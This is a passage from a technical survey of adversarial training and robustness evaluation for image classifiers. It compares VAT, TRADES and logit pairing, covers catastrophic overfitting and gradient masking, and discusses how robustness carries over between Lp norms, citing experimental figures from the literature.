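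Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it exposes the model to a wider variety of changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but pushing every final change to a corner of the ball, where each pixel value has moved by the full 8/255. This removed the variety without lowering accuracy under attack, which was 50.64%, against 50.48% with normal PGD. They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the changes shorter on average, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances. With the recommended step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel value is about 7/255. A step of 7/255 with no random start gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start (both with early stopping).

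The 16/255 run in the table fits this explanation. A step that large carries every pixel value to the edge of the ball wherever it started, so the changes are no longer shorter, and the collapse returns. A random start also doesn't prevent the collapse at larger radii or over longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

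VAT also starts from a random direction, but it always rescales the final perturbation to length ε, so it doesn't benefit from shorter changes. It computes the divergence only at the end of the jump, so nothing in the method stops the divergence from rising and falling again on the way there. Whether the original VAT collapses like this is an open question, because the tests by Miyato and colleagues could not have revealed it.

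These experiments also hint at the step size, which Zhai and colleagues did not report. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that one-step training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a small step gives some protection against changes much larger than the step. A step of 2/255 should therefore have left the models with some robustness at 8/255. Their accuracies of 0.12% and 2.27% look more like the collapse that follows a full-size step. This is a guess, because they were trained with far fewer labels and a different loss.

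### A one-step method that kept its robustness

Uesato and colleagues got a much milder result. They used 4,000 labelled and up to 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, and 1,000 labelled and up to 60,000 unlabelled images from SVHN. Their own method minimises VAT's KL penalty on the unlabelled images and uses ten PGD steps for the search. For comparison, they adapted VAT to the L-infinity ball by replacing its power iteration with a single FGSM step of length ε.

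Under a 20-step attack, training on the labelled pictures alone gave 32.5% on CIFAR-10 and 66.0% on SVHN. With all the unlabelled pictures added, the ten-step method did 12.9 and 16.9 points better. The adapted VAT trailed the ten-step method by 6.4 and 1.6 points, which puts it at roughly 39% and 81%. It was therefore more robust than training without unlabelled pictures, whereas the one-step models of Zhai and colleagues lost nearly all the robustness that their labelled pictures alone could have provided.

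Uesato and colleagues attacked with 20 steps and Zhai and colleagues with seven, so a weaker attack can't explain the difference. For SVHN, the small radius probably explains it. Uesato and colleagues used 0.01, or about 2.5/255, which is well below the 6/255 at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain one-step training still worked on CIFAR-10. Within such a small radius, the loss is close to linear, so nine more steps can increase the loss only slightly.

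Both papers used a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so something else must explain the difference there. The most likely cause is how they treated the labelled pictures. Zhai and colleagues used the same number of steps on all pictures, so their one-step models never trained on a strong attack. Uesato and colleagues write that they "always approximate each maximization with 10-steps of PGD", and they describe the one-step replacement only for VAT's own search. If the labelled pictures kept their ten steps, each batch of 128 contained about 14 pictures with strong perturbations.

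That may have been enough to prevent a collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training without a random start collapsed several times, but recovered each time after a few batches of PGD training and ended up robust. Still, Uesato and colleagues don't say outright which search their VAT baseline used on labelled pictures. Changing only that search would settle the question, but nobody in these papers ran that experiment.

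The starting point of the single step also matters. The KL divergence has no slope at the clean picture, so an FGSM step from there has no direction to follow. Uesato and colleagues had this problem with their ten-step method. A random start gets around it, but if the random change happens to make the model more confident in its answer, the search may go on increasing that confidence. Kim and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the sign of VAT's perturbation. To avoid these problems, Uesato and colleagues attacked the model's top class directly and used the KL divergence only for the training penalty. The description of the VAT baseline doesn't give a starting point, so it is hard to tell how well its single step worked.

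The two papers agree that more steps make the model more robust. How much robustness is lost by using a single step seems to depend on the radius, and possibly on whether any training pictures get a stronger search.

### TRADES

TRADES is the best-known method that combines a VAT-like penalty with a many-step search. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write its loss for a picture x with label y as

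$$-\ln p_\theta(y|x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

The TRADES paper puts the two distributions in the opposite order, but its published code uses the order shown here. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture, as in VAT. The second is the penalty, weighted by β, which is usually set to 6. The search takes ten PGD steps of 0.007 from a slightly perturbed copy of the picture. The steps add up to more than twice the radius of 0.031, so the search has room to change direction.

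Unlike VAT, TRADES lets the predictions for both the clean and the perturbed picture change during an update. This can matter on unlabelled pictures, because a model can make the penalty zero by giving every picture the same prediction. When Uesato and colleagues neither held the clean prediction constant nor used fixed labels, their model learned to assign equal probabilities to all classes on unlabelled pictures, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues tried both approaches on a small network and saw no difference in final performance. Researchers still use TRADES as a base for new methods, including in the TASER experiments of 2026.

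Carmon and colleagues also tested an adaptation of VAT to adversarial robustness, which they call straightforward. It applies the TRADES penalty, with its ten-step search, to the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and to 500,000 unlabelled ones from a large web collection. They compared it with robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier first labels the extra pictures and TRADES then trains on all the pictures. The attack used 40 PGD steps and five random starts.

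| Training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| VAT-like penalty, ten steps | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

A model trained with the VAT-like penalty, using a ten-step search, resists an attack that searches four times as long and repeats from several starting points. Ordinary self-training used the same extra pictures but did not search for damaging changes, and its robust accuracy was zero. So the robustness comes from training on those changes, not from extra data alone.

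The VAT-like model gained little from its half a million extra pictures. It beat the published TRADES model, which is a little larger, by 1.1 points. (When Carmon and colleagues retrained TRADES on a network the same size as theirs, it reached 54.1%.) Robust self-training used the same extra pictures and the same ten-step search, and did 6 points better than the VAT-like penalty. The two methods differ mainly in their targets. Self-training uses fixed labels from a classifier that is right on 96% of clean test pictures, while the VAT-like penalty uses the model's own predictions, which change throughout training. Carmon and colleagues suspect that a robust model is never accurate enough on clean pictures for its own predictions to be good training targets.

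Uesato and colleagues also found that fixed labels worked better on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled pictures, but their results suggest that the labels needn't be very accurate. When they replaced half of the fixed labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. Their explanation is that training on the unlabelled pictures mostly makes the model more stable, and that wrong labels can do this nearly as well as right ones. This is consistent with Carmon and colleagues' findings, since labels may help by staying the same as well as by being correct.

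The extra penalty on uncertain predictions, which had improved VAT's accuracy, was harmful here. When Carmon and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to the VAT-like method on a smaller network, accuracy under attack fell from 53.6% to 43.4% with a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 3, it fell to 15.4%, and clean accuracy dropped to 19.1%. A training method tuned for accuracy with few labels may therefore need more than a better search to produce robust models.

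### Still harder searches

Models trained with many steps also lose accuracy when the attack improves, but much less. Uesato and colleagues tested several published models and their own with an attack called MultiTargeted. It runs a separate search for each wrong class to raise that class's score above the true one, rather than searching for any wrong answer. Each search takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, for a total of up to 36,000 steps per CIFAR-10 picture. The last model in the table is their best, a very deep network trained with both fixed labels and the KL penalty on 200,000 extra pictures.

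| Model | Steps in training search | Easier attack | Harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, after its collapse | 1 | 86.7% (one step) | 0.0% (PGD) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 7 | 47.04% (20 steps) | 44.54% (MultiTargeted) |
| TRADES | 10 | 57.11% (20 steps) | 52.58% (MultiTargeted) |
| Uesato and colleagues | 10 | 63.65% (20 steps) | 56.30% (MultiTargeted) |

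The ten-step models trained on a search thousands of times shorter than MultiTargeted, yet kept close to nine-tenths of their measured robustness against it. This is the best evidence in these papers that a better training search removes errors rather than just moving them to where the training attack doesn't search. Uesato and colleagues' method also helped outside the L-infinity ball. In a short L2 experiment on CIFAR-10 with radius 0.87, it reached 55.2% with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled pictures, compared with 32.7% for the labelled pictures alone.

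The same results are a reason not to trust an attack just because running it longer stops lowering accuracy. When Carmon and colleagues increased the number of random starts against their self-trained model from 2 to 20, its accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 62.3%. A different attack can still find more. The best model of Uesato and colleagues scored 61.10% after 200 steps of ordinary PGD from 20 starting points, and MultiTargeted lowered that by nearly five points. Repeating a search shows only how much that kind of search can find, which is also why the plateau after VAT's first power iteration was weak evidence.

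Uesato and colleagues then checked for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to errors that exist. An attack that used only the model's outputs left accuracy at 64.9%, higher than PGD did, and on randomly chosen pictures PGD ended with nearly the same loss from every starting point. But on some of the pictures where MultiTargeted fooled the model and PGD didn't, the final loss varied between starts, which they took as a sign of gradient masking.

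## How a smoothness penalty can hide errors from gradient attacks

A longer search helps only if the gradients it follows lead towards errors, and a smoothness penalty can produce models whose gradients don't. Training computes the penalty at the input change that its inner search finds. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by making the model more stable or by making damaging changes harder for that search to find.

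The loss L̂ that an attack f reaches is the true worst-case loss L minus the model's obscurity, the term that Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2018:

$$\hat L(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,f)$$

Suppose the true worst loss near a picture is 3 and the search finds a loss of 2, so the obscurity, the gap between them, is 1. An update that lowers the search's result to 1 may have cut the true worst loss to 2, or it may have left the true worst loss at 3 and doubled the obscurity to 2. Training minimises only the loss the search finds, so both updates count as equal progress.

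Errors become harder for gradient attacks to find when the loss around an image is very flat or very rugged. On a flat loss, the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack no direction. A rugged loss has many small peaks, and the gradients lead the attack to a nearby one, where it gets stuck. Both can happen without the decision boundary moving.

Athalye and colleagues mostly studied defences that break gradients by design, such as those that add random or non-differentiable steps. A smoothness penalty adds no such steps to the network, so any gradient masking must arise during training, and the designers may not notice it.

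### Multiplying the logits by ten

The logistic model from the earlier example shows the flat case. Multiplying its weights by ten, to (30, 40), raises the logit at the point (0, 1) from 4 to 40 but leaves the decision boundary 0.8 away. Suppose an attacker may move the point by up to 1 and follows the gradient of the ordinary loss:

$$\nabla_x(-\ln p)=-(1-p)\,w$$

Using the larger weights reduces 1 − p from 0.018 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the length of the gradient from 0.09 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In theory this is harmless, because the tiny gradient still points the right way and attacks in the L-infinity ball use only the signs of its components.

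Computers round, however, and standard 64-bit arithmetic has no number between about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and 1, so p becomes exactly 1 and the computed gradient exactly 0. An attack that starts at the picture therefore never moves, no matter how many steps it takes. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the same thing happens once the logit passes about 17.

An attack on the logit itself avoids this problem because the logit's gradient is (30, 40) everywhere. A step of length 0.8 in the opposite direction leads to (−0.48, 0.36), where the logit is 30 × (−0.48) + 40 × 0.36 = 0. This point is on the boundary, so any further step in the same direction changes the answer.

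VAT's own search would also fail here, because it compares the probabilities at two nearby points and both round to 1. The penalty at this point would be zero, so it would not correct the model during training.

Something very similar happened with defensive distillation, a well-known defence that divides the logits by a constant T during training and drops the division afterwards. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network. Training makes the logits about T times larger to compensate for the division, so the network is extremely confident once the division is dropped.

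Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST with T = 100. The summed size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. They divided the logits by T again before computing gradients, made two other small changes to the attack, and fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of digits. The same attack, though tuned for distilled networks, fooled an ordinary network on 86% of digits.

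Croce and Hein found vanishing gradients in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues from 2019. Their gradient attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on clean pictures, but the full AutoAttack suite brought it down to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. (The model's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not been fooled themselves.)

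To avoid the problem in general, Croce and Hein gave one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 40 and the others have 10 and −20, the DLR is −30/60 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by ten gives −300/600, which is also −0.5. The DLR is positive only when a wrong class has the largest logit.

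### Logit pairing

A penalty on logits instead of probabilities can't be lowered by raising confidence. If all the logits grow tenfold, the squared difference between two sets of them grows a hundredfold. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a penalty of this sort. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures and added

$$\lambda\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2$$

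where f gives the logits, x is a clean picture and x′ is its attacked version. They noted the resemblance to VAT and compared the two penalties on MNIST. VAT's penalty improved on plain adversarial training, but logit pairing consistently did better. One reason they suggested was that the gradients of the KL divergence can saturate.

The main result was on ImageNet, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce a particular wrong class. Mixed adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy, and adding logit pairing raised it to 27.9%. None of the attacks took more than ten steps.

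A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 in the method's own evaluation code lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. In their plots, the loss around test pictures was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary model's, with a dip close to the picture. The attack needed more steps than against an ordinary model, but accuracy fell to about 0% for both.

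This settles the question for the released model but not quite for the original claim. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also tested two variants that Kannan and colleagues had proposed, which need little computation and don't search for damaging changes. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two random clean pictures, often from different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracies on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3. "Mixed" training uses half clean and half attacked pictures, and "full" training uses only attacked ones.

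| Training | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 200 larger steps | The same from 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Mixed, with logit pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
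| Full, with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two variants that need less computation had almost no robustness. Their loss surfaces contained many local peaks, and for some pictures only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. Adversarial logit pairing did much better, and Mosbach and colleagues concluded that it may add some robustness, though far less than the original paper claimed.

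The gain from logit pairing seems to depend on the kind of adversarial training it is added to. Under the strongest attacks, it improved mixed adversarial training by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version with 200 classes). On the same datasets, it changed full adversarial training by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Each figure is based on only 1,000 test pictures, so the smallest differences may be chance. Still, the results suggest that pairing partly makes up for half the pictures in mixed training being clean, and adds little when every training picture is attacked.

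Pairing without adversarial training is the closest of these methods to TRADES, because it combines an ordinary loss on clean pictures with a penalty on the worst change found. It was as robust as adversarial training on MNIST and slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, with 10.7% accuracy under attack, against 6.7% for full adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 17.2% under ten-step PGD to 0.8% under the strongest attack. The number of classes may matter, though the Tiny ImageNet models also trained on a different attack, which targeted the least likely class.

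Some of the benefit of logit pairing comes from smaller logits rather than from the pairing itself. Summers and Dinneen (2019) showed in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* that the pairing term always pushes the scale of the logits towards zero, unless the two sets of logits are already identical. On CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Directly penalising large logits gave slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing gave under ten-step PGD. Logit squeezing alone did badly under longer attacks, so a ten-step test is weak evidence of how much of that improvement was real.

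### TRADES runs that look better than they are

TRADES, which combines a VAT-like penalty with a ten-step search, has a much better record than logit pairing. But Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it can produce masked models too. They trained the same network several times on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One regular run scored 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run scored 28.72% and 10.42%.

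The unstable run was also more accurate on clean images, scoring 55.93% against the other run's 53.63%. Anyone choosing between the two by clean accuracy and PGD would have picked the model with half the robustness. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, revealed the weakness by reducing accuracy to 12.15%.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They did ten runs for each combination of batch size and penalty weight β. The table gives the number of unstable runs at a learning rate of 0.1.

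| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At β = 3 with a batch of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, and none were at 0.01. Training was more stable on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 with a batch of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6.

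Masking is rare at the usual β of 6. The original TRADES model for CIFAR-10 shows no sign of it either. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points below the published figure, and Square Attack was less effective than the gradient attacks. The danger is greater for researchers who tune β themselves, because a lower β usually means higher clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues reduced the learning rate during training, models with β = 1 averaged 62.73% on clean images and 28.80% under PGD, while those with β = 3 averaged 58.60% and 28.49%. Lowering β therefore seemed to raise clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Under AutoAttack, however, the models with β = 1 averaged 4.82%, compared with 22.86% for those with β = 3.

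TRADES trains the model to make similar predictions on a clean picture and an attacked one, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked picture with a fixed label. To find the attacked picture, TRADES searches for a change that makes the two predictions differ. Li and colleagues argue that the model can overfit to this search and end up in a state where most gradient attacks make little progress. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, except that the training attack takes ten steps instead of one.

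Several observations support this explanation. When the unstable run went wrong, its accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above its accuracy on clean ones, so changes meant to cause errors were instead helping. In the same period, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the weights spiked, while that of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. In a further test, standard PGD against the true label replaced the search, and the KL penalty was kept. The average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack fell from 14.71 points to 4.24, about the same as in regular runs, although clean accuracy was three points lower. Because the penalty itself was unchanged, this result points to the search as the source of the trouble.

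Some runs recovered by themselves after a large weight update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. The remedy imitates this by measuring how well the attack has converged after each epoch. If the result is bad, it does not save that epoch's model, and it adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, a general method for flattening the loss, increased the number of unstable runs at β = 3 from seven to all ten.

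### Tests for masking, and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, and cautioned that these might not cover every case:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that use only outputs do better than gradient attacks.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius doesn't help the attack.
- An attack with no limit on the radius still fails on some pictures.

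The last check takes little compute and would reveal the problem in the logistic model with a logit of 40, because a gradient attack doesn't move the input when the gradient is zero, even with no limit on the perturbation size.

The next table shows why no single attack is enough. It gives the accuracies of five models under three parts of AutoAttack and under the whole suite. Croce and Hein tested the first four models, which use CIFAR-10. The last row is from Li and colleagues and uses CIFAR-100. The Wang and Zhang model dates from 2019, and the "hidden-space" model comes from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

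| Model | Gradient attack, usual loss | Gradient attack, DLR loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.09% | 33.61% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Hidden-space defence | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Unstable TRADES run | 19.24% | 18.85% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

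Uesato and colleagues used an output-only attack called SPSA, which makes a small random change to all the pixels, then the opposite change, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. It cut one CIFAR-10 defence's accuracy from 75% to below 10%. But gradients can be misleading even when gradient attacks beat output-only ones. On the Wang and Zhang model, the output-only Square Attack did worse than the usual gradient attack, yet the model's true robust accuracy is at most half the figure from that gradient attack.

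The hidden-space paper ran this check and one other. It found that attacks with many steps beat one-step attacks and that gradient attacks beat output-only ones, and concluded that the defence does not obfuscate gradients. Croce and Hein later reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 32.32% to 0.28%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests a stricter version of the one-step check, in which a very large gap in favour of many steps is also a warning because it means the gradient at the picture itself is of little use.

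Output-only attacks can also be too weak to show how vulnerable a model is. SPSA with one start left the logit-squeezing model with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST. That was lower than under default PGD, which showed that PGD had overestimated the model's robustness, but the strongest attack lowered accuracy to 5.0%.

More steps and restarts exposed the weakness of logit pairing. They work best on rugged loss surfaces, where a new starting point may lead to a higher peak, but they don't help an attack whose gradient is zero. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of steps, because the loss under PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps. Their version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the radius. It halves the step size whenever fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stopped, and then resumes from the best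 point so far.

The obvious remedy for vanishing gradients is to change the attack's loss, which can make a large difference. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models while masking the pixels that combined large values with large gradients. Their method is unrelated to VAT and uses no adversarial training. One network kept 77.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 77.02% under AutoAttack's gradient attack with the usual loss, but only 1.28% when the same attack used the DLR loss.

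Zhang and colleagues describe this as robustness that depends on the attacker's objective, and note that the model uses no gradient-obfuscation mechanism. But the model has errors that the ordinary gradients don't lead to, which is gradient masking. They then added a consistency term and a penalty on the spread of the logits. Accuracy under the DLR loss rose to 43.29%, while accuracy under the usual loss fell to 36.92%. They did not run the full AutoAttack suite, so the second model's robust accuracy could be well below 36.92%.

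Changing the attack's loss would not have been enough to expose the hidden errors in the unstable TRADES run. Accuracy under the two gradient attacks differed by less than half a percentage point, and was nearly twice the accuracy under AutoAttack in both cases.

**Convergence measures.** Li and colleagues monitored training with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that has ended at the point x′, it estimates how much further the loss ℓ could rise within the ball if the slope at x′ stayed the same:

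$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x',\ \nabla\ell(x')\big\rangle$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is zero when the attack has either reached a flat spot or gone as far as the ball allows in the direction of the gradient. A second measure tracked how well the gradients at different attack steps agreed. In the unstable run, both measures changed sharply in the same epoch while accuracy under PGD barely moved, so they are useful for spotting rugged surfaces. On a flat surface, however, FOSC is misleading. At a logit of 40, the computed gradient is zero, so FOSC is also zero and the attack appears to have converged perfectly.

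**Attacks adapted to the defence.** An evaluator can work out why an attack fails and repair it, instead of running a fixed list of attacks. Carlini and Wagner did this when they divided the logits by T. Athalye and colleagues repaired attacks on defences that clean up a picture with a non-differentiable step before classifying it. Since the cleaned picture is close to the original, they ran the step as normal but computed gradients as if it left the picture unchanged. For defences with random steps, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. With these and similar repairs, they broke six of the nine defences in their study completely and one partially.

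Masking that arises during training is harder to repair, because no single component causes it. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced it by combining one-step adversarial training with a large random start and increasing label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct class less than full probability. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75%, but the model was not truly robust. The effect was much weaker with ten-step training.

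Their attack uses directions from a second model that has no masking, and it significantly lowered the accuracy of published defences that generally pass the checks of Athalye and colleagues. The second model's weak spots must be informative about the first's, and such a model may not exist. Even AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein recommend as a minimum test, can be improved. The RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists the best known accuracy for each model alongside the AutoAttack score.

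## Why smoothness under one kind of change does not cover another

Suppose the inner search finds the exact worst change in the perturbation set for every picture, and training keeps the model's answer constant throughout that set. An attacker who uses changes outside that set can still succeed, because training constrained the model only within it. How much protection carries over to a different set depends on the geometry of the two sets and on which features of the picture the model relies on.

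### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers according to its sign. Changing the input by r moves the score by w·r, so the attacker wants the r that moves it most within a size limit ε. If the limit is in L-infinity, the attacker can change every pixel value by ε in whichever direction helps, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit is in L1, the sizes of the changes can add up to at most ε, so the attacker does best to change only the pixel value with the largest absolute weight, and the score moves by ε times that weight. If the limit is in L2, the attacker does best to change the input along w, and the score moves by ε times the L2 length of w.

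In each case the multiplier is the dual norm of the weights. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. The answer changes once the score reaches zero, so the distance to the boundary in norm p is

$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Two linear classifiers can both have weight vectors of L2 length 1 and give the same picture a score of 0.5. One might put a weight of 1 on a single number and ignore the rest, while the other gives every number the same weight, 1/√3,072, or about 0.018.

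| Classifier | Sum of weights | Largest weight | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero weight | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal weights | 55.4 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3/255) | 27.7 |

An L-infinity attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 can fool the second classifier using less than a third of that limit, but can't fool the first, because that requires changing one number by 0.5. An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can make that change and fool the first classifier, but can't fool the second, because that requires changing at least 28 numbers, even if each goes from 0 to 1.

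VAT gives these two classifiers the same penalty, even if its search is perfect, because its penalty for a logistic model depends only on the score and the L2 length of the weights. Terjék notes that his adaptation of VAT could in theory use any distance between inputs, but that the power iteration limits it to L2 in practice.

A penalty over an L-infinity ball, like the one in TRADES, does distinguish between them. It favours a small sum of absolute weights, and so a model that relies on a few input numbers, which an L1 attacker can exploit. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied this for support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier. They build on a proof that, under mild conditions, training one against worst-case noise in some norm is equivalent to penalising the dual norm of its weights.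 The right defence against an attacker who changes few features is therefore to penalise the largest weight, which evens the weights out. They tested this on spam, described by the presence of 200 words, and on malicious PDF files, described by counts of 114 keywords. As the attacker changed more features, the classifier with that penalty lost accuracy most slowly. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that in linear models sparse weights favour L-infinity robustness, whereas dense ones can be nearly optimal for L2.

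*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) points out that changing the norm for a single linear classifier multiplies all distances to its boundary by the same factor. But if the boundary is a parabola, points that all have an L2 distance of 1 from it can have different L1 and L-infinity distances. A neural network's boundary is also curved, or at least bent, so no single factor converts its robustness in one norm into robustness in another.

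### Which balls contain which

Protection does carry over completely when one set contains the other. A model whose answer is constant throughout a ball is also constant throughout any smaller set inside it. For a change r to n numbers,

$$\|r\|_\infty\le\|r\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|r\|_\infty$$

An L2 ball that contains the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 must reach the corners of the L-infinity ball, where all 3,072 input values have changed by 8/255. This takes an L2 radius of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L1 ball needs a radius of about 96.4.

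The radii that researchers use don't always make the L2 ball large enough to contain the L-infinity ball. *S2O* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 models at two sets of radii. The first set uses 2/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. An L2 radius of about 0.43 would be enough here, so full L2 robustness would imply L-infinity robustness. The second set uses 8/255 and 1.5, and the L2 ball doesn't reach the corners of the L-infinity ball. In the other direction, an L2 ball of radius 0.5 includes a change of 0.5 to a single input value, and an L-infinity ball would need about 16 times its usual radius of 8/255 to include that change.

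Training on a larger ball creates other problems. An L2 radius of 1.74 is just enough to turn one pixel from black to white, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. With an L-infinity radius of 0.5, every pixel value can move to 0.5, so the ball around every photograph contains the same plain grey picture. No classifier can give that picture the right label for all of the photographs.

Resistance to two kinds of change can sometimes extend to a third. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) shows that a linear classifier that resists all changes in an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball also resists all changes in their convex hull, which contains every blend of the two. Its resistance to L2 changes follows from the inequality ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, where w is the classifier's weight vector. If the L1 radius is 12 and the L-infinity radius is 8/255, the linear classifier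 resists L2 changes up to at least √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61. For an arbitrary classifier, the same two radii guarantee resistance only up to about 0.22. The usual L2 radius is 0.5, according to *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021), so only the linear classifier is guaranteed to resist changes of that size.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a more general reason for optimism. They define a model's variation as the largest difference between its features at any two points in a picture's perturbation set, averaged over pictures. For linear features that don't stretch some directions far more than others, they prove that variation over one norm ball limits variation over another, up to a constant factor.

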